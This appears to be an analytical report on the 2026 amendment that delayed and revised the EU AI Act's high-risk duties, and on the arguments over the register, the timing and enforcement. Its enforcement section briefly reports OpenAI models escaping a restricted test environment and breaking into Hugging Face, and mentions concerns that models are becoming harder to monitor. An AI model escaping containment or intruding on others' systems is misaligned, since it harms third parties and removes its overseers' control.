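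Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate MEP, defended the register at the hearing, EU Perspectives reported. Days earlier, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had adopted joint opinion 1/2026. In their summary, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that deletion would weaken accountability and give providers an incentive to claim exemptions they were not entitled to. In February, campaigners and academics wrote to lawmakers that the register kept providers from getting around the Act's core duties (Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*).

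According to EU Perspectives, Nikolay replied that companies saw registration as cumbersome and that the AI Office would watch the market. The Commission's own figures weaken the claim that registration is cumbersome. Its staff estimated that dropping the duty would save a company about €100 on average, or roughly two and a half hours of work, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*. The duty was not due to start until August 2026, so companies had no experience of complying with it.

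Jurisdiction is a problem for her second answer. The proposal would have put the AI Office in charge of systems inside very large platforms and search engines, and of systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. A small firm's recruitment software would usually fall to a national authority. The Commission expected to need 53 full-time staff for the Office's new tasks, 15 of them from existing teams. Even a well-staffed authority can't ask for a company's self-assessment if it doesn't know the product exists, and the register was the easiest way to find out. The critics had a much stronger case on this point. In March, governments and Parliament's committees both moved to restore a simpler form of registration.

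The data protection authorities were less opposed to the delay itself. According to a summary on the Romanian regulator's website, dataprotection.ro, they accepted that some of the reasons for it might be "at least partially objective". But they asked lawmakers to keep the original date for certain duties, such as transparency, and to make the other delays as short as possible. This is harder for Nikolay to answer than outright opposition, because it accepts her premise. If missing standards are the reason for the delay, they justify it only for duties that depend on a standard. A company needs a standard to test a hiring tool for accuracy, but not to tell job applicants that it is using the tool. She could reply that the company must first know whether the tool is high-risk, but the Commission was responsible for explaining that and was late.

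### Uncertainty caused by the delay itself

Laura Caroli helped negotiate the AI Act as adviser to Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on it (Bracy, in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*). She objected that proposing a delay reduced the legal certainty Nikolay said it would provide, because companies had to plan for two timetables until lawmakers adopted the proposal.

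In February 2026, a firm selling recruitment software had to decide whether to keep preparing for August. If it did, it might pay for work that later standards would make it redo. If it stopped, and Parliament and the Council then failed to agree on the delay, it would be breaking the law in six months. Caroli told Andrews that everyone was "scrambling to try and understand" which dates would hold. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* likewise described the timeline as "very clunky and uncertain" for developers, their customers and regulators.

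The firm might not even have known whether the duties covered its product. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples. The Commission missed that date and said it was still working through months of feedback. It planned to release a draft for comment by the end of the month, then postponed it again. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* counted this as a second missed deadline. The draft came out on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), fifteen weeks late and less than eleven weeks before the duties were originally due to start.

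Caroli noted that the overdue guidelines were the only help for which the law itself set a date. "You're not giving clarity," she said. She thought the missed date also made the Commission seem to be putting more effort into changing the Act than into carrying it out. She was not neutral, since she had helped write the law and later signed the letter defending the register (epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*). But the missed date is documented, and in November the Commission had listed the overdue guidelines first among the twelve sets it was preparing.

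Nikolay spoke to LIBE a week before the deadline passed, so she was not replying to Caroli. Her case for taking more time comes closest to an answer, but it covers the certainty companies would have once the new dates were law and does not address the months before.

The prospect of a pause may also have slowed governments. In October 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned of a "vicious circle" in which member states put off naming their supervisory authorities because they expected a delay (Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). Many governments had already missed the August deadline while the Commission was still insisting on the original timetable, so the expected delay can't fully explain their lateness, but it could well have made them slower to catch up.

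Still, Caroli's argument does not show that the original date was workable. Withdrawing the proposal would have settled when companies had to comply, but it would not have produced the standards. Companies needed a quick decision. On 6 May negotiators were still meeting, with little time left to stop the original duties from applying (Table.Media, in *AI omnibus* (2026)), and Parliament gave its final approval only in June. Companies spent about seven months without knowing which timetable would apply.

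### Those who wanted a longer or simpler pause

Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, shared Nikolay's starting point but put it more bluntly. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she told Agence Europe in October 2025. She asked what the point was if companies lacked the guidelines and standards to comply. Stieffatre reported that the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause.

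Industry groups wanted more time than the Commission offered, but disagreed about what form the delay should take. Connect Europe and the mobile operators' association GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start dates tied to standards and official guidance. CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, came to prefer fixed dates and proposed the Commission's own long-stop dates. The lobby group Chamber of Progress cited the missed deadline for guidelines and argued that lawmakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

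How much these requests differed depended on whether the standards were delayed again. If the standards were in place in December 2026, a one-year grace period for hiring tools would end in December 2027, close to the Commission's long-stop date. If they came in June 2027, the same rule would postpone the duties until June 2028, and each further delay would postpone them again. The Commission therefore had good reason to refuse an open-ended link to the standards. The need for a date to plan around also favours CCIA's fixed dates over the Commission's trigger.

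Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was more concerned with procedure. Ermert reported that Voss urged colleagues not to let the Act's timetable rush them. According to EU Perspectives, he suggested taking the new dates out of the package and dealing with them separately. The Commission had at least considered this as a fallback. Neither Ermert nor Andrews records a reply from Nikolay.

The Commission set a precedent in 2025, when it separated a delay to the EU's sustainability reporting rules from its plans to rewrite them, and lawmakers adopted the delay in under two months. Doing the same for AI would have weakened the Commission's leverage, because the August deadline put pressure on Parliament to accept the other changes along with the dates. That gave Parliament a reason to split them. Members could have settled the dates early in 2026, then taken their time over the register and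 sensitive data, where the case for urgency was weakest. The split would also have addressed most of Caroli's objection, because companies would have known by spring which year to prepare for.

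## What lawmakers adopted and how the arguments have held up

Parliament and the Council accepted the Commission's delay but rejected its plan to tie the start dates to the readiness of standards. The duties for high-risk AI in listed uses such as hiring (Annex III) now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop and banned a kind of AI that its proposal had not mentioned.

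### From proposal to regulation

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. The two sides had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about Annex I, the list of product safety laws. They reached agreement on 7 May.

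In its final vote on 16 June, the European Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, but abstentions rose to 174, from 23 in the earlier vote. The Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the Official Journal published on 24 July. The law firm Garrigues described this as "at the very last minute" in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, but lawmakers shortened the wait to three days because twenty would have been too late.

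The table compares the 2024 law with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) and the adopted text.

| Matter | 2024 law | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I duties | From 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
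| Trigger | None | Duties start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that enough support exists | None |
| Registering systems that a provider considers exempt | Duty to register | No duty | Duty to register, with a shorter entry |
| AI literacy | Companies ensure that staff have enough | Commission and member states encourage it | Companies take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any level |
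| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market | Extra time until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| "Nudifier" systems | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Under the marking duty, providers must put a machine-readable signal in synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect where it came from. Systems that reached the market after 2 August 2026 have had to comply from the start.

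### Why lawmakers chose fixed dates

The European Parliament's announcement of the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason for fixed dates. Members were also wary of the power the trigger would have given the Commission. In February, *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) described the proposal as the Commission's attempt to regain control of the schedule and reported resistance in Parliament. The trigger would have required the Commission to judge support measures that it partly writes itself, and fixed dates remove the need for that judgement.

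The fixed dates are the Commission's long-stop dates, so lawmakers gave up the small chance of an earlier start under the trigger.

Lawmakers also removed the formal link between the duties and the support. A recital in the new regulation says the Commission should have the support ready "in due time", but recitals explain a law without creating duties. If the standards are late again, the high-risk rules will start without them, as they would have on the long-stop dates.

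### Whether standards were the real obstacle

Lawmakers accepted Nikolay's premise that the missing standards made the original date unworkable. But the European Union's regulation also cites delays in setting up national supervisory authorities and the system for assessing products, and in producing common specifications and guidance. Governments and the Commission, not the standards bodies, are responsible for those other delays.

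The standards were one of several obstacles, and for many companies probably not the first. Companies must first know whether a product is high-risk, and they have had a draft of the Commission's guidelines on that since May 2026. Lawmakers gave companies selling hiring tools sixteen more months, but did not extend the Commission's deadline under Article 6(5) for publishing the guidelines, which were already due.

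CEN and CENELEC planned to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026, which ends this month. Even a standard finished in December will bring no presumption of conformity until the Commission has checked it, and the Annex III date is less than twelve months away.

There is some evidence that the extra time is helping. From December 2027, public bodies and certain other users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment, is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited organisations to try it out. Nikolay said a delay would allow this kind of preparation, though the template comes from the Commission, not the standards bodies. In February 2025, by contrast, companies got the guidelines on the bans two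 days after the bans began.

### Whether companies gained legal certainty

A firm that sells recruitment software now has one date to plan for, which it would not have had under the trigger. On this point the adopted text serves Nikolay's aim better than the proposal she defended in January. Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, expressed the same aim in *Q&A* (Puggioni, 2026), an interview published on the day of the agreement. He said the digital omnibus responded to companies' calls for less uncertainty.

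But by the time the deadline changed, firms that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent the money. For a little over eight months, from 19 November 2025 until 27 July 2026, the Commission was asking for a later date while the legal deadline was still August 2026. The doubt shrank after Parliament's vote in March and again after the political agreement in May, but a careful firm could not treat that agreement as law. Garrigues expected many organisations to have to revisit their compliance plans, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also advised businesses to update theirs.

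Laura Caroli was therefore right that the proposal itself created uncertainty during those eight months, and Nikolay has been right about the period since. Part of the wait was avoidable. The April deal slipped because of a dispute about the product laws in Annex I, which had nothing to do with the date for hiring tools. If lawmakers had settled the dates separately, as Axel Voss suggested in January, the sellers of those tools would not have had to wait for that dispute to end.

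Companies that make regulated products are also still unsure what they will have to do. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be lifted. Its guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due a day earlier. A medical device manufacturer therefore knows that its duties begin in August 2028, but may not know exactly which ones apply until a year before then. Guidance for providers of Annex III systems on monitoring a product after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before they need it.

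### What lawmakers postponed, cut and added

Nikolay told Parliament that simplification was not deregulation. The new regulation likewise presents its changes as preserving the level of protection. For hiring tools and most other Annex III systems, that is largely true of the requirements themselves, which lawmakers only postponed.

In practice, the delay also suspends the right to an explanation in Article 86, as the Commission had acknowledged might happen. No hiring tool legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so until then a rejected applicant cannot invoke that right.

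The postponement will be permanent for some products, because most systems already on the market stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Lawmakers have clarified that the exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a given type and model. A manufacturer that sells one AI-guided diagnostic device in July 2028 can go on selling identical devices for years without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although medical device law still applies. The exemption may matter less for software that providers often rework, depending on how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

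Lawmakers also weakened the literacy duty, so a company must now support its staff's learning but does not have to achieve a particular result. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The definition now focuses on parts meant to prevent or reduce danger and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. The recitals exclude functions that serve only convenience or performance.

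The largest cut lawmakers made was to stop most of the AI Act from applying directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament presented this as the end of overlapping rules. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026), published on the German site netzpolitik.org, described the deal as a loosening of industry's duties. Either description could prove right, because the regulation demands a consistent level of protection but the Commission has yet to write the rules that would provide it.

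Nikolay's critics mostly won on the public register. A provider that considers its system exempt must still register it and name the legal ground, but no longer has to summarise why that ground applies or list the countries where it sells the system. A trade union can still find out that a company has exempted its hiring tool, but to learn the company's reasoning, it must persuade an authority to ask for the full assessment.

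The critics got less of what they wanted on sensitive data. Providers and users of all AI systems may now process it to find and correct bias, as the Commission had sought, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough.

The new ban adds a rule to the Act rather than simplifying it. Spain had proposed adding a prohibition, and Belgium supported its aim provided it did not delay the package, according to comments in the files of the Council of the EU. The adopted ban covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this, or if its general image generator lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. A user breaks it only by using AI for that purpose. The ban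 has applied since 2 December 2026 and counts against critics' claim that the whole package was deregulation.

### Whether the problem was timing or content

Some critics think Nikolay and her opponents were arguing about the wrong thing. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo believes the AI Act regulates too much and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gave itself more time. Postponing a badly designed duty from 2026 to 2027 leaves companies with the same duty a year later.

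Industry had given a similar warning while the text could still be changed. In February, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called a delay urgent and agreed that the standards would not be ready. But its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said that rushing the package through would "freeze unresolved problems for years". In its paper, *AI omnibus: a necessary pause to enable real simplification*, the association complained that a debate about dates missed the core issue.

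Raposo's verdict fits Annex III better than Annex I. A company with a hiring tool still faces nearly the same requirements, but machine manufacturers have moved to a different legal regime, and makers of other products may see some duties lifted in 2027. Lawmakers therefore did more than delay the rules for machinery, which DIGITALEUROPE had named first among the sectors in difficulty.

Raposo's criticism also does not refute Nikolay's argument, which never depended on the duties being too heavy. It does count against another claim Nikolay made to Parliament, that the package made European rules simpler. The delay may give lawmakers time to reconsider the content, but no company has yet had to comply, so lawmakers will know little more about how the duties work in practice than they did in 2024.

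### Enforcement since August 2026

Nikolay also said that authorities would be "ready to fully apply" the law when the date came. Nobody can check this for high-risk systems before December 2027, but there is early evidence from Germany. Its parliament scheduled the vote on the law naming the country's supervisors for 11 June 2026, ten months after the EU deadline, according to *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). On the original timetable, authorities would have had less than two months between that vote and the first high-risk duties. This supports her case that more time was needed, although the German government had caused much of the time shortage itself.

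The AI Office offers a more direct test, because lawmakers did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). An incident the month before showed that these powers might be hard to use. OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays the New York Times' finding that it was unclear whether the Act covered the case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The newspaper also reported that the Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people.

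Voss, who in January had urged Parliament not to rush, now complained that the Commission was too slow. In remarks that Uuk quotes from Politico, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Campaign groups, researchers and two MEPs urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, by evaluating models, imposing fines or removing models from the market. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their models.

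Four months is too short to judge a regulator by its fines, and a request for information is a normal first step. Staffing is a stronger reason to doubt Nikolay's prediction, because the Office's work will grow. The new regulation puts the Office in charge of AI systems largely as the Commission proposed, and adds systems built on a model from another company in the same group. Some of the systems it oversees will be high-risk, so from December 2027 it will also have to enforce the postponed duties. Under a recital, the Commission is to give the Office adequate staff and money, but the EU's budget negotiations will determine the amount.
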